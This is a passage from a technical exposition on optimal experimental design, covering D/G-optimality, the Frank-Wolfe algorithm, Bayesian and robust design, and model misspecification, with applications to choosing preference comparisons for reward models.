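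What remains is to show that some design reaches d, and that D-optimality is the way to get there. Take any design and move a small share α of its observations to a single input x, reducing all the other shares in proportion. At the start of this move, the logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate

v(x, ξ) − d

If v is above d at any input, moving some observations to that input increases the determinant. A D-optimal design therefore has v ≤ d everywhere. Its largest v is then exactly d, which makes it G-optimal as well.

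For the converse, suppose a design is G-optimal. A D-optimal design exists and has a maximum prediction variance of d, so the G-optimal design must have the same maximum. No small move can therefore increase the determinant of its information matrix. Because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the information matrix, any local maximum is also a global maximum, so the design is D-optimal.

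*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes the theorem as relating optimality for parameters to optimality for predictions. The theorem also helps with computation, because the maximum of a curve is awkward to minimise, while the determinant is smooth and every local maximum is a global maximum. Kiefer (1962), in *Two More Criteria Equivalent to D-Optimality of Designs*, showed that two criteria based on minimax regret, Savage's preferred version of minimax, also lead to the D-optimal design, again for estimating the whole curve.

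The agreement between D and G doesn't extend to all criteria. Kiefer and Peter Whittle later proved a general equivalence theorem, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes as covering criteria that are convex functions of the design. The theorem gives each of these criteria its own test for optimality, but their optimal designs can still differ. For the quadratic, A and I share an optimal design that differs from the one shared by D and G, and E has a third.

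All D-optimal designs have the same information matrix, although they may use different inputs. At least one of them needs no more than d(d + 1)/2 distinct inputs, and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) uses this limit for choosing comparisons. The limit is six for the quadratic, where three inputs are enough. It is about 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, so it may not help much in practice to keep the list of questions short.

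### Checking a design

The theorem lets one prove that a design is optimal without comparing it with every other design. One can guess a design, calculate v across the region and see whether v ever exceeds d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommended finding the largest determinant within some convenient family of designs, then using the third condition to check that no design outside the family does better.

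For the quadratic with equal shares at −1, 0 and 1,

v(x, ξ) = 3 − 4.5 x²(1 − x²)

The subtracted term is never negative on the interval, so v never exceeds 3. The design is therefore both D-optimal and G-optimal.

Suppose a cautious experimenter prefers five equally spaced points, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with a fifth of the observations at each. Then v is 4.43 at the two ends, 1.86 at ±0.5 and 2.43 in the middle. The average is 3, as it has to be, but the maximum is well above 3, so the design fails the test. The high values at the ends show that the design has too few observations there. Spreading the observations evenly over the whole interval is worse, with v reaching 9 at the ends. Smith was interested in even spreads because they can reveal that the assumed curve is wrong, and she tried adding extra clusters at the ends to lower v there.

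The test also gives a bound on how far a design is from the best one. The logarithm of the determinant is concave, so no other design can raise it by more than the largest v minus d. For the five-point design this difference is 1.43 and d = 3, so its D-efficiency is at least exp(−1.43/3), or 62%. D-efficiency is the fraction of the design's observations that an optimal design would need to do equally well on the D criterion. The actual figure is 84%, so the bound is loose here, but the experimenter can calculate it without knowing the optimal design.

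### Finding a design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm

The rate v(x, ξ) − d also shows how to improve a design. Valerii Fedorov's version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for maximising concave functions, uses it as follows:

1. Calculate v for every candidate input and find the input where it is largest.
2. Stop if this largest value is close enough to d.
3. Otherwise, move a share α of the observations to that input, reduce the other shares in proportion, and return to the first step.

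The share that increases the determinant most is α = (v − d) / (d(v − 1)), where v is the largest value just found. Starting from the five-point design, v is 4.43 at both ends, so α = 0.14 and the algorithm may pick either end. If it picks 1, the share there rises from 20% to 31%, and the other four fall to 17%. The largest v is now 5.12, at −1, so the second step moves 17% of the observations there. The shares are then 31% at −1, 26% at 1 and 14% at each of the three inner points.

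In these two steps, the determinant rises from 0.088 to 0.096 to 0.112, and its maximum is 0.148. The largest v rises from 4.43 to 5.12, then falls to 3.61. The worst-case variance can therefore get worse temporarily even though every step improves the determinant, so it is safer to keep the best design found so far than to stop at an arbitrary step. The basic algorithm also never fully removes a useless input, because each step only shrinks the shares at ±0.5 by some factor. A variant with "away steps" can remove observations directly from a poorly chosen input.

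The algorithm usually needs far fewer steps than its worst-case guarantee requires. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) gives a bound for the variant with away steps. With three weights and five candidate inputs, the bound guarantees that about 16,800 steps are enough to bring the determinant within 1% of its maximum. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits* (2021) uses a number of steps proportional to d log log d from a well-chosen starting point, where d is the number of features. In the experiments of *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023), which concerns learning from pairwise comparisons, 20 steps were more than enough. That paper estimates that each step takes about d²K² operations when there are K items to compare in pairs. With 4,096 features and 1,000 responses, a step takes about 17 trillion operations, which is little compared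 with training a language model.

The algorithm returns shares, which researchers then have to round to whole numbers of observations. With 100 observations, a split of 33, 34 and 33 raises the largest v for the quadratic only from 3 to 3.03. With very few observations, rounding matters more and the equivalence can fail, as Atkinson points out for the quadratic with four observations. The D-optimal plan then uses −1, 0 and 1 and repeats one of them, which gives a largest v of 4. The G-optimal plan uses −1, 1 and two points near ±0.49, which gives a largest v of 3.62. There is no general test for whether a plan in whole numbers is optimal, so researchers publish the best plans they have found, and others try to improve on them.

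### What the theorem implies for preference data

Researchers now use the theorem on preference data. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* runs the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to choose comparisons, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) relies on the theorem in a proof. In this setting, each input is a pair of responses, and its feature vector is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, as in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025). For ranked lists, a matrix of such differences replaces the single vector.

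The averaging argument gives a lower bound on the worst-case error for any choice of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison in which a person prefers A with probability p contributes p(1 − p) times as much information as a measurement with noise variance 1. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the variance of the estimated reward difference must be at least 4d/N for some pair that people compared. This holds for maximum likelihood in large samples, without a prior or a penalty on large weights. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the typical error for that pair is at least 0.40, enough to turn a 50% preference into an apparent 60%. Reducing it to 0.1 would take at least 1.6 million comparisons, whichever ones the developer chose. A good design can keep the worst pair's error close to the bound, but lowering the bound requires more data, fewer features or prior assumptions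 about the weights.

The factor p(1 − p) causes another difficulty because it depends on the reward difference between the two responses, and therefore on θ. The equivalence theorem still holds for any particular θ, but the best design for one θ may be poor for another. A developer therefore has to start with a guess at θ to choose the optimal comparisons for estimating it.

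## Bayesian experimental design and its dependence on the prior

A developer needs a guess before choosing comparisons, and that guess can take the form of a prior distribution. The statistician Dennis Lindley worked out how to use a prior to choose experiments, and *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) showed that his scheme covers most of the criteria in use.

### Lindley's scheme

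The experimenter chooses a design ξ, observes data y, and then takes an action a, such as reporting an estimate or picking a policy. A utility function u(a, θ, ξ, y) gives the value of the outcome when the true parameters are θ. The experimenter will know y when choosing the action, but not θ, so the value of a design is

U(ξ) = average over y of [ max over a of the average of u(a, θ, ξ, y) over θ given y ]

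The best design maximises U. The prior affects U through both the probability of each data set and what the experimenter should believe after seeing it.

Savage's ladder example shows how much the value of a test depends on the prior. If the climber gives a defect a 10% probability, the best act without the test is to use the old ladder, with an expected utility of −0.1. Following the test raises the expected utility to 0.665, so the test is worth 0.765. The same test is worth nothing to a climber who gives a defect a 0.1% probability, because even a failed test raises that probability to only about 2%, and the climber would still use the old ladder.

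Researchers often have no particular action in mind and just want to learn θ. For this case Lindley proposed measuring uncertainty by entropy, the average of −log p(θ), and maximising the expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = entropy of the prior − average over y of the entropy of the posterior

The expected gain is never negative, but this does not guarantee that an experiment will teach us something. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) points out that the expected gain is an average over data sets generated from the prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the experiment will produce different data, and the expected gain is a poor guide to what anyone will learn.

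### A prior that acts like earlier data

For linear measurements with normal noise, the expected information gain has a simple formula. Let the noise variance be σ² and let the prior for θ be normal with covariance matrix σ²R⁻¹. After n observations, the posterior is also normal, with covariance matrix σ²(nM + R)⁻¹, where M is the design's information matrix. The entropy of a normal distribution is a constant plus half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, so

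EIG(ξ) = ½ log det(nM + R) − ½ log det R

The second term is the same for every design, so the experimenter should maximise det(nM + R), a rule called Bayesian D-optimality. Chaloner and Verdinelli note that statisticians who don't use priors maximise the same expression when they add observations to an earlier experiment, where R is the information from that experiment. The prior therefore affects the choice of design in the same way as data from an earlier experiment, even if no such experiment took place.

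Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate two unrelated quantities, θ₁ and θ₂, and can afford 100 measurements. Each measurement concerns one of the quantities and has noise variance 1. The prior precisions (one over the variance) are 50 for θ₁ and 1 for θ₂, as if the experimenter had already measured θ₁ 50 times and θ₂ once. With n₁ and n₂ new measurements, the determinant is

(n₁ + 50)(n₂ + 1)

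The two factors always add up to 151, so their product is largest when both equal 75.5. The best design gives 25.5 measurements to θ₁ and 74.5 to θ₂, while ordinary D-optimality gives 50 to each. If the prior is right, the improvement is modest, since an even split of 100 measurements provides as much information as about 92 divided optimally.

Suppose the prior mean for θ₁ is wrong by 1, which is about seven prior standard deviations. The posterior mean gives the prior mean a weight of 50/75.5, so on average the estimate is still wrong by about 0.66. The reported standard deviation is 1/√75.5 ≈ 0.115, so the truth lies nearly six reported standard deviations from the estimate. The experimenter would still record an information gain of 2.37 nats, because entropy measures how sure the experimenter is, whether or not the belief is correct. *Optimal experimental design* explains that in this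 kind of model the observed data affect the posterior mean but not the posterior covariance matrix. The Bayesian versions of the letter criteria use only the covariance matrix, so a wrong prior mean has no effect on them.

The design causes only part of this error. The table shows what happens to the estimate of θ₁ if the experimenter uses the prior for the design, the analysis, both or neither.

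| Measurements of θ₁ | Analysis | Average error | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 | with the prior | 0.66 | 0.115 |
| 50 | with the prior | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 25.5 | data only | 0 | 0.198 |
| 50 | data only | 0 | 0.141 |

Using a wrong prior only to choose the design makes the estimate less precise, but the reported standard deviation still reflects the estimate's actual error. The overconfidence comes from using the wrong prior in the analysis.

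The experimenter could also catch the error by checking the data against the prior. The mean of about 25 measurements would typically fall about four standard deviations from the prior's prediction. A more precise prior weakens this check. If the prior precision for θ₁ were 95, the best design would measure it only three times, and the same error would produce a discrepancy of 1.7 standard deviations. At a precision of 101 or more, the best design never measures θ₁. Chaloner and Verdinelli found the same behaviour in trials that compare new treatments with a control, where the best design may put nobody on the control, and they acknowledge that some people might not consider this an experiment.

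More data reduce the problem. With 10,000 measurements, the best design gives 49.8% of them to θ₁, and the wrong prior mean shifts the estimate by 0.010, less than the reported standard deviation of 0.014.

Adding R also makes the matrix invertible when the data leave some combination of weights untested, as happened when only A and B were compared. This is convenient for a network with thousands of features, but the prior alone then determines the estimate of an untested combination.

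A-optimality fits Lindley's scheme, with squared error as the loss, but not every criterion does. Chaloner and Verdinelli could find no utility function behind the Bayesian versions of E- and G-optimality, which take a worst case over directions and inputs respectively, so they considered the Bayesian justification for both unclear. Tarek recovers E-optimality, but only by taking a worst case over the direction in which the prior is uncertain.

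### Best guess, average or worst case

With yes-or-no answers, the best design depends on θ through p(1 − p), the information in each comparison. Suppose a developer wants to measure the reward of a new response by comparing it with reference responses whose rewards are already known. The information is 0.25 if the two rewards are equal and 0.018 if they differ by 4, because nearly everyone then gives the same answer. The ideal reference therefore has the same reward as the new response, but the developer doesn't yet know that reward.

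Statisticians have three main ways around this. To compare them, suppose the references have rewards of −4, 0 and 4, and the developer can pay for 100 comparisons. The developer gives 80% probability to a reward near 0, and 10% each to rewards near −4 and 4. The errors below come from the usual large-sample formula, and the analysis does not use the prior.

| Approach | Comparisons with −4, 0, 4 | Typical error if the reward is 0 | Typical error if it is −4 or 4 | Typical error averaged over the prior |
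|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess (0) | 0, 100, 0 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Average over the prior | 18, 64, 18 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Worst case | 34, 32, 34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Chernoff proposed the best-guess approach in 1953. It treats one value of θ as if it were true and picks the best design for that value. If the guess is right, no design does better, but here a wrong guess nearly quadruples the error. Even the figure of 0.75 understates the error, because if the true reward is 4, there is a 16% chance that all 100 people prefer the new response, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate infinite.

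Designing an experiment around a best guess can also leave the experimenter without an answer if the guess is wrong. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe an experimenter who wants to find the turning point of a quadratic curve between −1 and 1 and guesses that it is at ½. The best design for that guess puts half the observations at 0 and half at 1, where the curve would have equal heights if the guess were right. If the heights differ, the experimenter learns that the guess was wrong but cannot tell where the turning point is, because two points do not determine a quadratic.

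The second approach averages the variance, or some other criterion, over a prior. Chaloner and Verdinelli justify it as an approximation to Lindley's expected utility. *Optimal experimental design* reports that some statisticians call the approach "pseudo-Bayesian", since the experimenter may discard the prior after using it to choose the design. In the table, this approach loses a little accuracy at the most likely value and gains a lot at the less likely ones.

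The worst-case approach needs a range of rewards rather than probabilities, and the choice of range can matter as much as the choice of prior. Suppose the developer also allows for rewards of −8 and 8 but has the same three references. The worst-case design then puts 50 comparisons on each of the outer references and none on the middle one. This raises the typical error at a reward of 0 from 0.33 to 0.75, even if nobody seriously expects a reward of 8. If the developer capped the loss, giving those values a tiny probability in a prior would barely change the average loss. For this problem, averaging over a prior seems the better default unless there is a solid reason for the limits of the range.

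Asking questions in batches makes all three approaches safer, because the developer can estimate θ from the first batch before designing the second. This usually helps when the answers are yes-or-no, but not in a linear model with known noise, where the data don't affect which design is best.

### A prior from 54 earlier trials

Chaloner and Verdinelli tested these ideas on trials from a laboratory at the University of Minnesota. To measure a drug's potency, staff gave each of six equally spaced doses, from 2.5 to 5.0, to ten mice and counted the survivors about a week later. They then estimated the LD50, the dose that kills half the mice. The laboratory had run 54 such trials on different batches of one drug, nearly always with the same design because it was convenient.

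Chaloner and Verdinelli used the 54 results to form a prior for the next trial. The prior covered the LD50s and slopes seen so far and gave more weight to values near the middle. The best design under this prior used four doses between 3.07 and 4.13, with 30% of the mice at each outer dose and 20% at each inner one. The laboratory's design had 1.52 times the expected variance, so the best design would have needed only about 40 mice to match the expected variance of the laboratory's design with 60.

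They then tried a uniform prior over the same range, to roughly represent what staff might have believed before the trials. The table gives the expected variance of three convenient designs, each with the same number of mice at every dose, as a multiple of the lowest achievable.

| Doses | Concentrated prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
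| 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

Under the uniform prior, the laboratory's usual practice was already close to optimal. The four-dose design is within 13% of the best under both priors, which is a stronger reason to choose it than being exactly optimal under only one.

This prior is closer to Neyman's hybrid plant example than to a personal opinion, because it describes how often different potencies had occurred. But each estimate includes chance error from a trial with only 60 mice, and a rough calculation from the reported slopes suggests that this error accounts for more than half the variance of the 54 estimates. The prior therefore probably overstates how much the true LD50s varied, which is an error on the cautious side. Using the prior also means assuming that the next batch will resemble the earlier ones. A developer who builds a prior from earlier rounds of preference data makes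 a similar but less reliable assumption, because each new language model writes different responses.

The mouse study was retrospective, as nobody had run a trial with the Bayesian design. In 1995, Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one case study in which researchers had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a scientific experiment before running it.

### Coherence, and whose prior counts

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) argues that Bayesian design is the only approach of its kind that is self-consistent and uses all the available information. One model and one prior determine which question to ask first, how to interpret the answer and what to ask next. The expected information gains from the separate steps add up to the expected gain from the whole sequence. An experimenter who designs around a best guess and keeps revising it loses this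 property, because Fisher information adds up across observations only while the guess stays fixed. The paper also argues that it is contradictory to design an experiment around a point estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure, and that anyone who averages over a prior instead is arguably already a Bayesian.

Coherence doesn't make a prior correct, though. The experimenter in the example with two quantities was coherent but was wrong by nearly six standard deviations. Other people may also ask why they should accept an experiment built on one person's opinion.

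One reply is to use the prior for the design and leave it out of the analysis. Chaloner and Verdinelli favour criteria that allow this, and Tarek formally separates the designer's prior from the one used for inference. Disagreement about the prior then does less harm. For example, a sceptic with a prior precision of 1 for both θ₁ and θ₂ would rather split the measurements evenly. To the sceptic, 100 measurements divided 25.5 to 74.5 are about as informative as 87 divided evenly, which is a tolerable loss. But the reply fails when the designer is so confident about θ₁ that it gets no measurements, because the sceptic then has no data on it.

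Another reply is to look for a design that does well under a set of priors. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, give the example of a doctor with two blood tests for a disease. Test A practically never misses a case but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time for both groups. If the patient has a 50% chance of being ill, both tests have an expected information gain of about 0.22 nats. At other probabilities they differ:

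| Prior probability of illness | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A doctor who trusts the 50% figure has no reason to prefer either test. A cautious doctor who allows for anything from 30% to 70% should choose B, because its lowest gain over that range is higher. Go and Isaac generalise this by taking the worst case over an ambiguity set, which contains every prior within a chosen Kullback-Leibler distance of the stated one. The 30% to 70% range corresponds to a distance of about 0.08 nats.

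Someone has to choose that distance, and Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) show in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that no choice is neutral. Their ambiguity set also allows for errors in the likelihood. With no limit on the distance, the set includes worlds in which the data are unrelated to the parameters, so every design has a worst-case gain of zero. They call the amount of robustness a "subjective" modelling choice, much like the prior. People using an ambiguity set therefore have to agree on its size instead of on a single prior. That may be easier, because people who cannot agree on a probability of 50% may well agree that it lies between 30% and 70%.

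### What researchers can now compute

Outside simple models, the expected information gain has no formula, and for decades estimating it took too much computation for the method to be practical. For each simulated data set, the computer must average over the prior to find how probable those data were, and it must then average the results over many data sets. Cutting this nested method's typical error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary simulation.

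Rainforth and colleagues describe two ways to recover the ordinary rate. The first is to train an approximation to the inner average once and reuse it for every data set. The second is to combine inner averages of different sizes so that their biases cancel. Researchers can also improve a design by following the gradient of the expected gain, without fully estimating the gain for every candidate.

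Deep adaptive design, a method for experiments that adapt as answers arrive, does most of its computation before the experiment. Researchers train a neural network on simulated experiments to choose the next question from all the previous questions and answers. The trained network runs almost instantly and can plan several questions ahead. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) cautions that researchers had so far demonstrated such methods only on rather simple problems, and lists the lack of efficient ways to represent a changing posterior as an obstacle to larger ones.

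Noisy estimates are still a problem, because an optimiser tends to select designs whose estimated gain is high by luck. Abdulsamad and colleagues address this by choosing a probability distribution over designs and penalising distributions far from uniform. In a regression problem with ten parameters, their method fell short of the best design by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.28 for a naive optimiser using the same number of simulated data sets.

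Preference data avoid part of the difficulty because a single comparison has only two possible answers. A computer can go through both instead of simulating them, which leaves only the average over the prior to estimate. But a batch of 100 different comparisons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, too many to go through, so the nested problem returns.

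## What happens to a design when the assumed model is wrong

Both Kiefer's designs and the Bayesian ones assume a model that specifies which features matter and how the answers depend on them. More data usually correct a wrong prior but may not correct a wrong model. Box and Draper objected on these grounds in 1959 and proposed choosing designs on the assumption that the model is always somewhat wrong.

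### Variance and bias

If the fitted model cannot match the true curve, each prediction contains two errors. Variance comes from noise, and would differ if the experimenter repeated the experiment. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many repetitions. Box and Draper average the squared error over the region where the experimenter wants predictions:

average squared error = average variance + average squared bias

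The variance falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of measurements n grows. The bias depends on where the measurements are but not on how many there are, and none of the five letter criteria includes it.

Suppose the true curve is 0.5x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the noise has variance 1, and an experimenter fits a straight line to 200 measurements. The D-optimal design for a line puts half the measurements at each end, which guarantees a standard error of at most 0.1 across the interval. The curve has height 0.5 at both ends, so the fitted line is nearly flat at 0.5. The true height in the middle is 0, so the prediction there is wrong by about 0.5, about seven times its standard error. With 20,000 measurements, the standard error in the middle falls to 0.007, but the error is still about 0.5. The experimenter can't detect this error from the residuals, because a line can pass through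 the average measurements at both ends whatever they are.

Now let c be the average of x² over the measurements. For any symmetric design, the fitted line is on average flat at 0.5c, so the bias at x is 0.5(c − x²). Averaging over the interval gives

average variance = (1 + 1/(3c)) / n

average squared bias = 0.25 × (c² − 2c/3 + 1/5)

The variance falls as c grows, so a designer who looks only at variance pushes the measurements outwards. The bias is smallest at c = 1/3, for example with half the measurements at −0.58 and half at 0.58. Moving the measurements there from the ends cuts the average squared bias from 0.133 to 0.022. The average variance rises from 0.0067 to 0.010, but their sum falls from 0.140 to 0.032.

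A reward model can fail in the same way. Suppose people prefer medium-length answers, which have a reward 0.5 higher than the shortest and longest answers. A developer who assumes that reward is linear in length compares the shortest answers with the longest, because that comparison gives the most information about the slope. People split evenly between the two, so the developer concludes that length doesn't matter, although 62% of people would choose a medium-length answer over either extreme.

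### How wrong the model has to be

The best compromise depends on the size of the curvature, which the experimenter doesn't know. Box and Draper argued that people usually choose a model whose bias is about as large as its variance, though they admitted that this idea is "not very precise". In that case, the best typical distance of the measurements from the centre is 0.62. It is 0.72 if the variance is four times the squared bias, and 0.58 if there is no noise. For the curve above, with 200 measurements, it is 0.60. Because these distances are so similar, Box and Draper suggested that anyone who has to simplify might do better to ignore noise than bias.

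Their advice goes too far if the model is very nearly right. The end-point design has a smaller total error than the design at ±0.58 as long as the coefficient of x² is below 1.22/√n, or 0.087 for 200 measurements. However, an experimenter could not confirm that the coefficient is that small. Even if all 200 measurements went into the best design for estimating it, the standard error would be 0.14, and the ratio of the threshold to the standard error is the same for every n. Near the threshold, the choice of design hardly matters. The end-point design does serious harm only when the curvature is larger. The experimenter could detect curvature that large, but only with measurements away from the ends.

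Box and Draper therefore wanted a design to test the model as well as fit it. The design at ±0.58 cannot detect a curve because it takes measurements at only two points. The table compares four designs, each using 200 measurements to fit a straight line.

| Design | Average variance | Average squared bias if the truth is 0.5x² | Average squared bias if the truth is 0.5x³ | Standard error for the coefficient of x² |
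|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 0.0067 | 0.133 | 0.019 | no estimate |
| Half at each of ±0.58 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.012 | no estimate |
| 1/6 at each end, 2/3 in the middle | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.15 |
| Even spread | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.24 |

The third design is best at detecting a quadratic, but it does no better than the end-point design if the truth is a cubic. The even spread has the least bias in both cases. Box and Draper proved more generally that if the truth is a polynomial of any degree, a design minimises the average squared bias when its moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of an even spread up to a high enough order. They did not recommend even spreads in every case, because real curves are usually smooth and the low-order terms matter most.

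With k variables and a spherical region of interest, the distance from the centre that minimises bias is √(k/(k + 2)) times the radius. That is 0.58 of the radius for one variable and 0.91 for ten. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B it would be 0.9998, so the correction would almost disappear. This is not reassuring, because nearly all the volume of such a sphere lies close to its surface, and an average over the volume gives almost no weight to errors near the centre.

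### The dispute over Kiefer's criteria

In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) traced doubts about the scientific relevance of the letter criteria to the discussion of Kiefer's 1959 paper. Atkinson points out that Box did not comment in that discussion, and Kiefer's complaint about careless readers was aimed at others. In the 1982 paper, Box warned that users "dazzled by impressive but poorly comprehended mathematics" may not notice the "naive framework" in which a design is optimal.

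His wider complaint was that statisticians treat an investigation as static, with one model, one design and one set of data. He argued that scientists alternate between estimating a model's parameters and criticising the model itself. He thought Bayes' theorem was right for estimation but could not do the most important part of criticism. That part requires checking whether the data would be surprising if the model were true, and the end-point design makes this check impossible.

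Kiefer's theorem applies only to the assumed model, and an experimenter who suspects a curve can add x² to that model. This works well in this example. A quadratic fitted to equal numbers of measurements at −1, 0 and 1 has an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.032 for a line fitted to well-placed measurements. But if the truth is 0.5x³, measurements at the same three points produce a straight line with an average squared bias of 0.019, and again nothing in the data reveals the error. Adding terms also becomes impractical with many features. The squares and pairwise products of 4,096 features would add about 8.4 million weights.

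### The worst case over a neighbourhood of the model

In 1975 the statistician Peter Huber applied minimax reasoning to the model itself. He assumed that the true function is a straight line plus a deviation h(x), which can have any shape as long as its average square over the interval is at most η². The experimenter looks for the design that minimizes the largest average squared error over all such functions. Douglas Wiens later extended the approach to several variables and other criteria.

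The worst-case error here is unbounded for any design that measures only at a fixed set of points. The deviation h could consist of narrow spikes at exactly those points, tall enough to ruin the fit but too thin to add much to the average of h². Spreading the measurements smoothly avoids this. If the spread is even, the fitted line is on average the best straight-line approximation to the truth, so the average squared bias is at most η² whatever shape h has.

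With 200 measurements and η² = 0.022 (the squared bias that the best line leaves when the truth is 0.5x²), the minimax design is almost even, with measurements about a third denser at the ends than in the middle. Its worst-case average squared error is 0.0320, compared with 0.0322 for an even spread. An experimenter with only a rough idea of η can therefore use an even spread and lose very little.

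In practice, 200 measurements still occupy 200 points, and the deviation could spike at all of them. Choosing the points at random solves this, because the deviation can no longer depend on where they fall. Abdulsamad and colleagues credit Waite and Woods (2022) with a minimax analysis of random designs, limited to linear models. One could also reasonably object that real curves don't have spikes at the points an experimenter chooses. According to Draper and Guttman's *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes* (1992), William Welch proposed in 1983 to cap the deviation at every point instead. This rules out tall spikes, but the experimenter has to choose the cap.

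### A prior on the omitted terms

William DuMouchel and Bradley Jones published a Bayesian fix in 1994, which SAS cites in the documentation for its statistical design software. They divide a model's terms into primary terms, which the experimenter is sure to need, and potential terms, which are probably small. The design maximises the Bayesian D-criterion, det(nM + R), where M covers both kinds of term. The prior precision in R is zero for primary terms and 1/τ² for potential terms, so τ is the typical size the experimenter expects for a potential term's coefficient.

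In the example, the intercept and slope are primary and x² is potential. With τ = 0.5 and 200 measurements, the best design puts 34% of the measurements at each end and 32% in the middle. If the truth is a straight line, the largest standard error of the fitted line is 0.111, compared with 0.100 for the end-point design. In return, the experimenter can estimate the coefficient of x² with a standard error of 0.15, small enough to detect a value of 0.5, which seems worth the small loss of precision. But if τ is 0.071 or less, the best design is again the end-point design, with no measurements in the middle.

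The prior also helps with the analysis. Suppose the experimenter adds the x² term with τ = 0.5 after using the end-point design. The data contain no information about the curvature, so the reported standard deviation in the middle rises from 0.07 to 0.505, which fairly describes an error of 0.5. However, the prior protects only against departures that the experimenter has included as terms. The x² term does not describe a kink at x = 0.3, and nobody may have thought to include one.

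Draper and Guttman also treat the omitted coefficients as random, but they keep least squares and add the resulting variation to the variance of the fitted values. In their typical cases, the measurements end up slightly inside the region of interest. However, their criterion measures how much the fitted line varies, not how far it lies from the true curve. With 200 measurements and a typical coefficient of 0.5, it puts the points at ±0.39, although ±0.60 would minimise the total error, and the points keep moving towards the centre as the number of measurements grows. Draper and Guttman also applied the D criterion directly to the enlarged variance. With two or more variables, the best design under that criterion spread the points without limit, so allowing for bias does not help if the criterion is unsuitable.

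### Why an ordinary prior does not help

Bayesian design has the same weakness if the prior covers only the terms in the model. If the intercept and slope have independent normal priors with variance 1 and the model omits x², the expected information gain is 5.30 nats for the end-point design and 4.76 for an even spread. Lindley's criterion therefore selects the end-point design, although its squared bias is six times as large. The posterior then concentrates around a flat line at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07 in the middle of the range.

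When the assumed model is wrong, more data makes the experimenter more certain of a wrong line, and the design determines which one. With unlimited data, an experimenter who measures at the ends becomes certain of a line at 0.5, and an experimenter who measures at ±0.58 becomes certain of one at 0.17. Both would reach the same answer if the model were correct. The "true" intercept and slope of a wrong model have no meaning until someone specifies which inputs matter.

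Work on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples, addresses this problem directly. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe a method by Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) that subtracts a penalty from the expected information gain when the chosen inputs differ from those in a reference test set. In the example, a test set spread over the whole interval would shift measurements away from the ends. The method requires a test set that represents future use, which a developer may not have. Catanach and Das (2023) instead ask the experimenter to specify a larger class of models, still assumed to contain the truth, and then examine how the value of a design varies across that class.

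### Letting nature change the model

Abdulsamad and colleagues describe design as a game between an experimenter and nature. The experimenter picks a probability distribution over designs. Nature sees this distribution, but not the design drawn from it, and replaces the experimenter's joint model of parameters and data with a less informative one. The Kullback-Leibler distance between the two models, averaged over the designs, can be at most ρ. The experimenter aims to maximize the information gain under nature's worst-case choice.

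The solution changes how the experimenter should learn from data. Instead of Bayes' theorem, the best response to the worst case is the tempered posterior

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α, with α between 0 and 1

The radius ρ determines α. As ρ shrinks to zero, α approaches 1 and the update becomes the ordinary one. As ρ grows without limit, α falls to zero and every experiment becomes worthless. For small amounts of distrust, the robust gain is roughly the ordinary gain minus a penalty for how much the gain varies across outcomes.

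With normal noise, tempering makes each measurement count as α of a measurement. If α = 0.1, the 200 measurements at the ends count as 20, and the error in the middle is about two reported standard deviations instead of seven. The estimate hardly changes. With 20,000 measurements, α would have to be 0.001 to keep the error at about two reported standard deviations, because the bias does not shrink with more data.

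Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, the noise in a regression had heavier tails than the model assumed. In the other, which compared two variants with 100 people, the counts varied more than the model allowed. Intervals from the ordinary posterior contained the truth much less often than they should have, and tempering improved their coverage. In the comparison of variants, the typical error of the estimates fell from 0.106 without tempering to 0.071 at α = 0.147. More cautious tempering, at α = 0.011, raised the error to 0.120, which was worse than not tempering at all.

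These results depend on a correct prior. At α = 0.147 and below, the best design gave everyone the same variant and relied on the prior to estimate the other variant's rate. This worked because the simulation drew the true rates from that same prior. If the prior is wrong, tempering can increase the error. In the earlier example with two quantities, where the prior mean for θ₁ was off by 1, counting each of the 25.5 measurements as a tenth of a measurement would raise the average error from 0.66 to 0.95.

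Nor does the method repair the design in the curvature example. For a linear model with normal noise, the robust gain works out as

½ log det(αnM + R) − ½ log det R

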